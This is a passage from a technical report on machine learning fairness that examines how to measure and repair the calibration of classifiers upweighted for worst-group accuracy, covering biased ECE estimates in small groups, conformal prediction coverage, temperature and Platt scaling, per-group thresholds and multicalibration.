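Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the problem using realistic confidences. They took an image network's confidence distribution, simulated outcomes that matched it perfectly, and calculated ECE with 15 bins on 200 cases at a time. Across a million simulations, ECE was consistently large even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls the effect "folding", because taking the absolute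 value folds negative errors onto the positive side.

Folding can also hide an improvement. Suppose a model overestimates every probability in a small group by 5 points, and upweighting removes this error entirely. With 10 cases per bin and true probabilities near 0.8, the expected ECE falls only from about 0.109 to 0.101. The random error in each bin is much larger than 5 points, so removing the overestimate hardly changes the ECE.

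Folding may account for much of the ECE in some of the group figures earlier in this report. Surana's ERM classifier of toxic comments had an ECE of 0.144 on the 83 comments that mention Jewish people. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 83 comments evenly over 15 bins with confidences near 0.8, its expected ECE would be about 0.13. Real classifiers usually have confidences closer to 1, which reduces the noise, so part of the 0.144 is probably real calibration error, but 83 comments are too few to tell how much.

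*Simple, general strategies* finds the same bias in the integrated calibration index, which uses a smooth curve instead of bins. The hospital comparison by Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues also used a smooth curve. The paper cites a study whose smallest racial group was less than a tenth the size of its largest. With a tenfold difference in size, noise alone makes a calibrated model's measured calibration error about three times as high, on average, in the smaller group.

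The placement of bins seems to matter less. *KAISEN* (2026) calculated ECE for 1,248 combinations of patient group and clinical prediction, first with ten bins of equal width and then with ten bins containing equal numbers of patients. The average ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-sized groups, and both methods ranked the combinations in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.96). The number of cases per bin matters more. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias in a squared version of ECE becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

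Petersen and colleagues encountered these problems in one of their datasets, which covers 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia and is used to predict who will reoffend. They tested the model on 20% of the offenders and examined 41 groups with at least 100 people each. The uncertainty was so high that they could say almost nothing about which groups had reliable predictions.

Their other dataset covers more than 400,000 people, and the task is to predict a diagnosis of depression. Here they could see that some groups had better calibration than others and that the badly calibrated ones tended to be small. They used a measure corrected for most of the small-sample bias, so this difference is probably real. It gives some reason to expect that minorities would benefit from better training. (Half of the people in this dataset had depression, by design, so the predicted risks would be far too high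 for the general population.)

### Measures that suit small groups

The simplest alternative is the *signed bias*, the average predicted probability minus the observed frequency. Random errors in opposite directions cancel, so a calibrated group has an expected signed bias of zero whatever its size. On 150 cases with a true probability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.03, so a bias of 10 points would usually be detectable. But real errors can also cancel, for example when a model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

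The calibration intercept and slope defined in the previous section are more informative because a slope far from 1 reveals errors of that kind. One can fit both separately in each attribute group. If equal group weights on CelebA only shifted the log-odds, the slopes would stay at 1 and the intercepts would be −3.88 for men and −1.14 for women. SubpopBench reports only a single ECE for the whole test set, which can't show this difference.

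A *debiased* calibration error estimates how much of each bin's squared gap comes from chance and subtracts it. With 10 cases and a true probability of 0.8, the expected squared gap is 0.016 even under perfect calibration. If the observed frequency is f, the estimator subtracts f(1 − f)/9, which also averages 0.016. Roelofs and colleagues found that this worked best for perfectly calibrated models. For miscalibrated ones, they preferred using as many bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. Petersen and colleagues combined the two methods, with at least 10 cases per bin, and got less bias than with either alone.

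*Cumulative differences* need no bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the n cases by predicted probability, S₁ to Sₙ, with outcomes R₁ to Rₙ equal to 0 or 1, and plot

C_k = (1/n) · Σ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ), summed over the first k cases

If the model is calibrated, the graph stays close to zero. Where the model overestimates, the graph slopes downwards, and its steepness equals the size of the error. The range of the graph, its highest value minus its lowest, summarises the total error. Chance also creates some range, which for large samples is expected to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of Cₙ. Dividing the range by this standard deviation therefore puts groups of different sizes on the same scale.

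The table compares what these measures give for a perfectly calibrated model when the true probabilities are near 0.8.

| Measure | 150 cases | 15,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with 15 equally full bins | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Signed bias | 0 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.003 |
| Debiased squared error | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Range of cumulative differences | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| The same range divided by the standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.6 |

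(The scaled range tests whether an error exists. It is not a measure of the error's size, because a fixed error gives a higher value in a larger group.)

A newer method, *V-ECE* (2026), also avoids bins. It uses separate data to estimate whether each probability is too high or too low, then averages the gaps between probabilities and outcomes, counting a gap as positive if it is in the estimated direction and negative if it is not. A wrong guess about the direction affects the result only in proportion to how miscalibrated the model is at that probability.

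One can also compare a group with the whole population instead of with perfect calibration. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* uses smooth curves for this and calls the difference the relative calibration error. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) uses cumulative differences. In a simulated population of 50,000 with a group of 5,000, the group's outcomes differed from everyone else's at scores near 0.25. Diagrams with 10 bins blurred this difference, a diagram with 50 bins showed it among a lot of noise, and the cumulative graph showed it clearly.

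A study could fairly easily test whether upweighting helps an attribute group by reporting each group's intercept and slope before and after upweighting, with confidence intervals. Petersen and colleagues recommend separate intervals for each group, which they compute by repeatedly resampling the group's test cases.

### Well-calibrated shortcuts

A model can be calibrated within every attribute group and still rely on the wrong feature. In the earlier example where fog hides the bird, the ideal ERM model is calibrated on each background in the training mix, but its probabilities depend only on the background.

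Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this combination in language models. They fine-tuned five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification datasets. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On AG News, a news topic classification dataset, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcuts by this definition, and all five models had an ECE of only 0.01.

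Bihani and Rayz conclude that models with lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results on this point are mixed.

| Dataset | Model | Predictions that use shortcuts | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | BERT | 67% | 0.11 |
| CoLA | BART | 54% | 0.22 |
| TREC (what kind of question is it?) | BERT | 97% | 0.39 |
| TREC | BART | 91% | 0.02 |

The model that used more shortcuts had the lower ECE on CoLA but a much higher one on TREC. Some of the two-label results are also hard to believe. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the models had F1 scores of roughly 0.90 to 0.95 but ECEs of 0.44 to 0.47. If these were confidence ECEs, the models would have to be right more than nine times in ten while giving most answers barely more than 50% confidence. A calculation error seems more likely, and it could affect the CoLA result too.

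The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include the word "awesome" in a positive review, even though that word is a good reason to call the review positive. The AG News result still supports the weaker claim that a model can have a very low ECE while relying heavily on a few telling words. A low ECE for the minority group is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped using the shortcut that upweighting was meant to remove.

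### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and pass a case to a person. For this, confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't have to match how often the answers are right. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the worst group. They used CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments, MultiNLI and a version of CheXpert in which the label is whether there is fluid around the lung and the attribute is whether the patient has a medical support device, such as a chest tube. Each group is a combination of label and attribute.

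They trained networks by ERM and let them abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold increased average accuracy on all five datasets, but worst-group accuracy often improved little or not at all.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the worst group as ERM abstains more |
|---|---|
| CelebA | Falls |
| Waterbirds, CivilComments, CheXpert | Sometimes rises and sometimes falls |
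| MultiNLI | Rises from 65% to 75% when the model answers half of the cases |

The gap widened even on MultiNLI, because accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the more confident the network was about an image from the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. A second way of measuring confidence, which reruns the network with random parts switched off, gave similar results.

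The explanation uses the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when its prediction is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins form a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution centred above zero, abstaining removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so accuracy rises. If the centre is below zero, most answers are wrong, and abstaining removes a larger share of the right ones, so accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove this for a broad family of symmetric distributions. The result fits CelebA, where ERM classified fewer than half of the worst group correctly.

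When they then trained the networks with Group DRO, abstaining now improved accuracy on the worst group of every dataset. The improvement was about as large as if the network had spread its abstentions over the groups at random, while keeping the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, though it still fell slightly short of that on Waterbirds and CheXpert. Accuracy also fell for two groups in MultiNLI when the network answered only about 20% of all cases. Very few predictions remained in those groups, and 17 of the 20 most confident ones that Jones and colleagues inspected had wrong labels in the dataset.

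This is the clearest evidence that training for the worst group can make confidence more useful for that group, though the study did not measure whether calibration improved. Jones and colleagues define confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted label, so a blond man's margin is half the log-odds of "blond". Equal group weights would shift the log-odds by 3.88, raising every blond man's margin by 1.94. This shift makes the probability of "blond" too high for men as a whole, but it can also move blond men's margins above zero, where abstaining helps. It lowers the margins of non-blond men, but most of those start far above zero.

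### Prediction sets and worst-group coverage

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a set of labels instead of one. *Conformal prediction* chooses these sets so that they contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. It scores each possible label for an image, with a high score when the model gives that label a low probability. It then uses held-out images with known labels to find the threshold that 90% of the true labels' scores fall below. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is no higher than that threshold.

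Octadion and colleagues studied these sets on Waterbirds and CelebA. In their title, they say that "calibration" beats robust training, but by calibration they mean setting this threshold, and their method does not change the model's probabilities.

Coverage is a sensible goal even for a group defined by its label. Among waterbirds on land, it is the share of birds whose prediction set includes "waterbird", and 90% is achievable. However, the usual guarantee holds only on average over all images. With features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, an ordinary model covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. These birds made up 2.5% of the data used to choose the threshold, so covering about 91% of the other images was enough to reach 90% overall.

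The remedy is a separate threshold for each of the four groups. A photo's true group is unknown because it depends on the label, but the method can test each label in turn. For a bird on land, it compares the "waterbird" score with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the "landbird" score with the threshold for landbirds on land. Using separate thresholds raised the ordinary CLIP model's coverage of the worst group from 51% to 85% without retraining.

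Octadion and colleagues compared five ways of training the final layer on features from four networks: ERM, DFR, Group DRO, training on a balanced subset, and a method that upweights images on which an earlier model did badly. For a given network and dataset, worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 0.358 with one shared threshold, but by at most 0.024 with a threshold for each group. They also retrained a whole ResNet-50 in three ways and found similar results on Waterbirds.

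| Training | WGA | Worst-group coverage, shared threshold | Worst-group coverage, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 56.8% | 86.5% |
| Sampling groups equally | 46.6% | 48.5% | 86.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% |

Training can help the worst group a great deal when all groups share a threshold. On CLIP features, DFR with a shared threshold reached 85% coverage, about the same as ERM with group thresholds. But the gain depends on whether training improves the group's accuracy. In the table, sampling the groups equally lowered both WGA and coverage.

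Octadion and colleagues acknowledge that setting a separate threshold for each group brings every group close to 90% by construction, whatever the model, so the small differences under group thresholds are not very surprising. The results for a shared threshold are more informative because they show how badly it can fail and how much that failure depends on training.

Octadion and colleagues left out 33 of their 200 runs because WGA was below a minimum they had set for each method. These included ERM with two of the four networks on CelebA. Restoring the excluded methods raised the largest difference under group thresholds only from 0.024 to 0.027. But their main prediction, fixed before the experiments, required worst-group coverage within 2 points of the target for every training method. This condition and a second one on the shared threshold both held in only one of the eight combinations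 of network and dataset, and that combination also failed once they restored an excluded method.

Most of this shortfall in worst-group coverage is probably noise. Under group thresholds, coverage averaged 90.2% over the four groups, but the lowest of four noisy numbers is usually below their average. When Octadion and colleagues simulated an exactly valid method, its worst-group coverage was 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, close to the observed 86.6% and 88.0%.

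The CelebA results also provide little evidence about rare groups. Octadion and colleagues resampled the test images so that blond men, normally the smallest group, made up 47.5% of them. The 7,095 examples of blond men came from only 140 different photos. Both datasets have only two labels. The ResNet-50 also had lower worst-group accuracy than in published work, for example 51% instead of 73% for ERM on Waterbirds.

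Using group thresholds requires knowing the attribute, but an estimate may be enough. When Octadion and colleagues predicted the attribute from the image features, worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points of the result with the true attribute in 30 of 34 cases. They advise against using these predictions to make decisions about individuals when the attribute is sensitive.

Higher coverage also makes the sets larger. For the ordinary CLIP model, the average set for waterbirds on land grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. At least 28% of these sets must therefore contain both "waterbird" and "landbird", which guarantees that the correct label is included but gives the user no information. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions using prediction sets. Equalising coverage between groups led to larger differences in outcomes than any other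 rule tested, because it made the sets for some groups larger than for others.

Better training may shrink the worst group's prediction sets. With group thresholds, the best of the other training methods gave this group smaller sets than ERM in five of the six combinations where ERM met the minimum WGA. On CLIP features for Waterbirds, for example, the average fell from 1.28 to 1.16 labels. The evidence is too weak to rank the methods, and in three of the six combinations at least one other method gave larger sets than ERM.

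## Can calibration after training repair the probabilities and keep the worst-group gain?

*Post-hoc calibration* uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. When upweighting gives the four CelebA groups equal weight, a man whose true probability of being blond is 10% gets a prediction of 84%, so the ideal model labels him blond. A calibrated model would give him 10%, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5. Calibrating the probabilities while keeping the decisions that raised worst-group accuracy therefore requires moving the cut-off too. This works well when the system knows the attribute or can predict it.

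### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides all a model's logits by one number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two labels, this divides the log-odds by T. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it towards 0 or 100%. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy and WGA don't change.

Temperature scaling can repair a network that is equally overconfident everywhere, but it can't undo a log-odds shift. With T = 2, the man's 84% becomes 70%, and with T = 10 it becomes 54%, but no temperature takes it below 50%. The ideal group-weighted model gives a probability above 50% to every man whose true probability lies between 2% and 50%, so temperature scaling can't bring any of these predictions below 50% either.

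Using more temperatures doesn't remove this limit. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate temperature for each attribute value. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) trains a small second network to predict a temperature for each input, because a single temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. Both methods leave the top label unchanged, so neither could bring the man's probability down to 10%.

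Brahmbhatt and colleagues found that separate temperatures lowered ECE on all seven of their tabular datasets, but by only 0.3% to 2.3% of its previous value. Their test sets held between about 60 and 660 cases, so changes this small could easily be noise. The models had also been trained without upweighting.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, provide better evidence on networks trained for the worst group. They fitted a temperature on 500 examples for each network that Jones and colleagues had trained with ERM and Group DRO. They then measured ECE on similar data and on shifted data, in which the attribute goes with the opposite label. The table gives ECE in percent.

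| Test data | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, similar | 8.2 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 0.5 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 31.8 | 17.7 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| MultiNLI, similar | 9.0 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| MultiNLI, shifted | 22.7 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| CivilComments, similar | 3.7 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| CivilComments, shifted | 30.0 | 23.3 | 9.9 | 6.3 |

On similar Waterbirds data, a single temperature removed nearly all of Group DRO's calibration error. The network was right about 93% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most about 7. Its ECE of 14.8 therefore means it was mostly underconfident, perhaps because of the strong penalties on large parameters that Group DRO needs. The "similar" data also seem to have had balanced backgrounds, since ERM was right only about 88% of the time there, compared with about 97% on the training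 mix. If so, Group DRO's probabilities needed correction mainly for underconfidence and little for the mix.

On CivilComments, temperature scaling lowered Group DRO's ECE only from 10.2 to 8.1. Kumar and colleagues chose each temperature so that average confidence matched accuracy. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others, which cancel in the average. A shift towards "toxic" would produce this pattern.

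On the shifted data, Group DRO was better calibrated than ERM both before and after scaling, as expected of a network that relies less on the attribute. Scaling improved ERM's calibration there too, but its ECE was still 13 to 23.

### Subtracting the known shift

Whoever chose the weights knows the log-odds shift they should cause, and can subtract it. If r = w(1,a)/w(0,a) is the ratio of the two labels' weights at attribute value a, and q is the upweighted model's probability, the corrected probability is

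p = q / (q + r · (1 − q))

This correction brought the scores of Caplin and colleagues' pneumonia networks back to the observed rates. It needs no held-out data, but it does need the attribute if r depends on it. However, the ideal corrected model has the same probabilities as the ideal ERM model, so if the cut-off stays at 0.5, it makes the same decisions and the gain in WGA disappears.

The same idea works for populations other than the training set. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a change in how common the label is at each attribute value. If its share goes from π to π′, the correct log-odds change by

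log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)]

A CelebA model trained with equal groups behaves as if half of all men were blond. To use it on the original photos, where 2.0% of men are blond, we subtract 3.88 from every man's log-odds of being blond. For a new collection in which 10% of men are blond, we subtract 2.20. The correction is exact only if each of the four groups, blond and non-blond men and women, looks the same in both collections.

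Estimating π′ doesn't require labels from the new population. If a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 24% of the patients at a new hospital, then the share of ill patients there, π′, must satisfy 0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.24, so it is 20%. In experiments by Asiaee and Aryan, 500 unlabelled cases per attribute group seemed to be enough for such estimates. They tested the effect on accuracy and on gaps between groups, but not on calibration.

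They also prove that this kind of shift leaves accuracy unchanged within each group defined by label and attribute, as long as the decision rule stays fixed. A gain in worst-group accuracy should therefore carry over to a new group mix, but the probabilities need a new correction each time the mix changes.

The main risk in subtracting the shift is that the model's actual shift may differ from the one the formula gives. In the study by Andersen and colleagues, oversampling should have given the boosted trees for deaths in intensive care a calibration intercept of −3.03, but the intercept was −0.91. Subtracting the full 3.03 would have made the predicted odds of death about one-eighth of the true odds. It is safer to check the correction on held-out data or to estimate it from them.

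### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

*Platt scaling* learns a correction of the form

logit p = α · logit q + β

by choosing the α and β that minimise log loss on held-out data. The constant β can remove a log-odds shift, and α can correct general over- or underconfidence. *Isotonic regression* instead fits the step function of the score that best matches the outcomes without ever decreasing. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the error, but it needs more data.

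Both methods preserve the order of the scores, except where isotonic regression creates ties, but they can move cases across the cut-off. To keep the old decisions, one can apply the same map to the old cut-off. For example, if Platt scaling gives α = 1 and β = −3.88, the old cut-off of 50% becomes 2.0%.

A single calibration map for everyone can't repair a shift in predicted probabilities that differs by attribute. On CelebA, a model trained with equal group weights can rank a man above a woman who is more likely to be blond. No single map that preserves order can reverse that ranking, but separate maps for men and women can.

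*KAISEN*, an auditing method for clinical risk models, fits a separate Platt map for each patient group. It then chooses a decision threshold for each group to narrow the gap in error rates between groups while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. The second step doesn't affect calibration, because thresholds change only the decisions, not the probabilities.

| Method | Can it undo a shift that differs by attribute? | Decisions with the cut-off at 0.5 |
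|---|---|---|
| One temperature, or one per attribute value | No | Stay the same |
| Subtracting the known shift | Yes, if the model follows the formula | Return to those of ERM |
| One Platt or isotonic map for everybody | No, only an average shift | Can change |
| A Platt or isotonic map per attribute value | Yes | Can change |

### Replacing weights with thresholds

Passing the cut-off through the map suggests a simpler approach, which is to skip the weights and change only the threshold. The ideal upweighted model predicts label 1 when q is at least 0.5, which means that its odds are at least 1. Its odds are r times the true odds, so the condition is

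r · p / (1 − p) ≥ 1

Solving for p gives

p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

A calibrated model with this threshold therefore makes the same decisions as the ideal upweighted model with a threshold of 0.5. For men in CelebA, where r is 48.2, the threshold is the 2.0% mentioned earlier. A system can report that a man has a 10% chance of being blond and still label him blond, since 10% is above 2.0%.

The threshold 1/(1 + r) is also best for someone who considers a missed case r times as bad as a false alarm, as in the calculation of net benefit for cancer referrals. Choosing weights therefore means deciding how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Setting a threshold makes that decision visible, and people can revise it without retraining the model. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw the equivalence in their ovarian tumour data, where lowering the threshold identified as many additional cancers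 as balancing the classes did.

Writing the weights as thresholds can also reveal that they have an unwanted effect. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common fairness method that weights each combination of group and label so that group and label become statistically independent. Because the method keeps the label's overall frequency, it moves every group's predictions towards that frequency. In one of their simulations, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority.

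The weights lowered the minority's log-odds by 0.26, which is equivalent to keeping the original model and raising the minority's threshold from 50% to 56%. Few people would deliberately set a higher threshold for a group with more disease. With logistic regression, the share of minority cases the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Five other types of classifier showed the same pattern, with the missed share rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds as an alternative, but did not test them.

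### How well do thresholds work on the benchmarks?

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, tested this approach on ordinary networks. They multiplied each label's probability by a factor and predicted the label with the highest product. They chose the factors that gave the highest WGA on validation data with known attributes. With two labels, multiplying only the probability of "blond" by r is the same as predicting "blond" when its original probability is above 1/(1 + r).

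A second version uses separate factors for each attribute value. Since the attribute may be unknown at test time, another network predicts it from the image. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, one threshold | ERM, threshold by predicted attribute | Group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
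| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | – | 64.7 | 67.7 |

These results fit the theory well. On CelebA, group weights lower the threshold for both men and women, so a single lower threshold gives most of the gain. On Waterbirds, the equivalent thresholds for "waterbird" are 1.6% on land and 85% on water. A single threshold can't be both lower on land and higher on water, and it raised WGA by only 5 points, compared with 13 for separate thresholds.

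Adjusting thresholds also lowers average accuracy about as much as retraining does. On CelebA, choosing a single threshold for the highest WGA lowered ERM's average accuracy from 95.5% to 92.2%, compared with 93.2% for Group DRO. On a dataset of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, adjusting thresholds raised WGA only from 34.5% to 35.7%, but group weights and Group DRO did worse than ERM.

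Seo and Han did not measure calibration, but their method can leave the probabilities that users see unchanged, so it need not worsen ERM's calibration. One could calibrate the ERM network first and then choose the thresholds.

### When thresholds can't replace weights

The equivalence needs the attribute. If an input leaves the attribute uncertain, the odds of the ideal upweighted model are

Σₐ w(1,a) · P(1,a | x) / Σₐ w(0,a) · P(0,a | x)

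where P(1,a | x) is the probability that input x has label 1 and attribute a. The overall probability of label 1 isn't enough to calculate this. Two photos may each have a 10% chance of showing a blond person, but the upweighted model gives a much higher probability to the one that clearly shows a man than to the one that clearly shows a woman. A model that predicts all four combinations of hair colour and sex contains everything the formula needs.

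Predicting the attribute is often easy in these benchmarks, because a feature that misleads ERM has to be easy to learn. For CelebA, Seo and Han trained the network that predicts sex on only 0.1% of the training set, about 160 photos. It was right 92.6% of the time, and worst-group accuracy using its predictions was still 88.4%.

In medicine, policy may be the obstacle to setting separate thresholds by race. Ionescu and colleagues note that using race as a model input is contested and that developers often remove it. Separate thresholds would meet the same objection, although upweighting does something similar less visibly.

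Upweighting may also change what a real network learns. No threshold can help an ERM network that never learned to recognise the bird. But if the network learned the bird and adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for a water background, a separate threshold for each background removes the problem completely. Waterbirds seems close to the second case, because ERM with separate thresholds has high WGA and because of the earlier finding that ERM's features represent the bird well. Seo and Han acknowledge that their method doesn't remove bias from a network's features, but suspect that existing training methods may not either.

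To test whether upweighting does more than shift the log-odds, one can measure AUROC separately for each attribute value, before and after upweighting. A log-odds shift doesn't change the order of the cases within each attribute value, so it doesn't change this AUROC. If the AUROC rises, upweighting has improved how the network ranks those cases, which adjusting thresholds cannot do.

It then makes sense to keep the upweighted network, fit a separate Platt map for each attribute value, and transform the original decision threshold with each map. This corrects the probabilities and preserves worst-group accuracy. Nobody appears to have published worst-group accuracy and calibration error for an upweighted network before and after such a repair.

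### Averaging an ordinary and a robust network

Another option is to keep both an ordinary network and a more robust one. Kumar and colleagues calibrated each by temperature scaling and then averaged their probabilities. The robust networks came from several training methods, including Group DRO. On 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new continent, the average was more accurate than either network.

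| Model | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of the two | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Their theory assumes that the two networks make independent errors for a given label. The average should then be more accurate than both networks if the misleading feature is weak or missing in the new data. If the feature points to the wrong label, as the background does for waterbirds on land, the average's accuracy should fall between those of the two networks.

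The three Group DRO datasets are of this last kind. On the shifted Waterbirds data, the averaged predictions were right 81.1% of the time. Group DRO alone must have been right at least 87% of the time, because its mean confidence was 92.5% and its ECE was 5.5. Averaging therefore loses part of the gain for the groups that upweighting is meant to help.

Calibrating the networks before averaging them helped a good deal on Waterbirds, where the average of the uncalibrated networks was right only 66.9% of the time. Without calibration, an overconfident ERM network outweighs an underconfident Group DRO network in the average. But on the shifted CivilComments data, calibrating first lowered the accuracy of the average from 76.0% to 71.8%.

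The averaged probabilities may need calibrating again. Suppose two calibrated networks each give a bird an 80% chance of being a waterbird, the two types of bird are equally common, and the networks' evidence is independent. Each network's odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1, so the correct probability is 94%, but the average is 80%. Kumar and colleagues knew that multiplying the odds is better in theory, but found averaging somewhat more reliable on shifted data.

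### Multicalibration

A separate map for each attribute value becomes difficult when attributes overlap. An older Black woman belongs to several groups, and calibrating for one of them can disturb the others. *Multicalibration* requires a model to be calibrated in all of the chosen groups at once. The original algorithm looks for a group and a level of predicted probability where the predictions are wrong on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats this until it finds no large errors. (A later section covers the theory.)

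Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this algorithm and a newer family of algorithms on five tabular, two language and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset, mostly from attributes such as race, sex and age, and left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data. They ran the algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular datasets alone. They mainly measured the worst group's calibration error, with a version of ECE that smooths over predictions instead of sorting them into bins.

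| Dataset | Model | No calibration | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending survey | Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Medical spending survey | Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| CivilComments | DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Amazon reviews | ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Multicalibration did little to improve worst-group calibration in small neural networks trained by ERM on tabular data, which were already about as well calibrated as it could make them. It helped badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes a lot, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. In the larger networks for images and text, multicalibration improved worst-group calibration in five of six cases. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, because it is fast and has no settings to tune.

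Two details make the tabular results harder to interpret. On the medical spending survey, the original algorithm's results are identical to three decimal places for all six types of model. The settings chosen for it probably gave all of the data to the multicalibration step, leaving none to train the model. If so, the algorithm replaced naive Bayes instead of repairing it. The survey also has only about 10,000 people, so the smallest permitted group would have about 50, and fewer in the test set. Much of the remaining error of about 0.09 could be small-sample noise, which would hide real improvements.

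Multicalibration needs a lot of data. Hansen and colleagues cite a bound for the original algorithm in which halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample by 16. The required sample is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data. On a mortgage dataset, holding out 40% of the training data for multicalibration gave the lowest worst-group error, but holding out 10% gave the best accuracy, by about 2 points. Reusing the training data for multicalibration sometimes worked, but on a credit dataset it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1.

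None of these models was upweighted. A model with a large log-odds shift is badly and systematically miscalibrated, so it may well benefit as much as naive Bayes did. Multicalibration can also change how the model ranks cases, and then no single threshold will reproduce the old decisions. But a system could keep the upweighted model's labels and show the new probabilities next to them.

*MCGrad* (2025) tests a version of the procedure meant to be practical for very large systems, comparing it with the original algorithm and with isotonic regression. On a bank marketing dataset, the new version lowered all five reported error measures by about 40% to 60% compared with the uncorrected model. On another dataset, its results were close to those of isotonic regression.

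### Which data to calibrate on, and how many minority cases

The calibration data should have the same group mix as the population in which people will use the probabilities. If a hospital calibrates its model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the predicted risks will be right only for a population where half the patients are ill. The shifted results for ERM in the first table above show how large the error can be when the mixes differ.

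Fitting a separate map for each attribute value relaxes this requirement. The map for women depends only on how often women with a given score fall ill, so the share of women in the calibration data doesn't matter. A hospital can therefore recruit extra patients from a minority for calibration, as long as it doesn't choose them by whether they are ill. If it does choose them that way, it can correct the map with the formula for a known change in the frequency of illness.

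The number of minority cases with the rarer label limits how precisely we can estimate the map. If we estimate only the constant β for men in CelebA, its standard error is at least about one divided by the square root of the number of blond men.

| Blond men in the calibration data | Random CelebA photos needed | Standard error of β | Range for a true probability of 10% (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
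| 4 | 500 | 0.5 | 6% to 15% |
| 25 | 2,900 | 0.2 | 8% to 12% |
| 100 | 11,700 | 0.1 | 9% to 11% |

The 500 examples that Kumar and colleagues used are enough to fit one temperature for a whole dataset, but a random sample of that size from CelebA would include too few blond men to measure calibration reliably for that group.

Choosing a threshold is somewhat easier than estimating a probability. Seo and Han repeated their CelebA experiment with smaller validation sets. With 1% of the full set, which would contain about two blond men, a single threshold still gave an average WGA of 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was 10.3 points. With 10%, WGA was 82.4% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, almost as good as with the full set. Using separate thresholds for 20 clusters of similar images required more data. WGA then fell from 88.7% with the full set to 60.4% with 1%.

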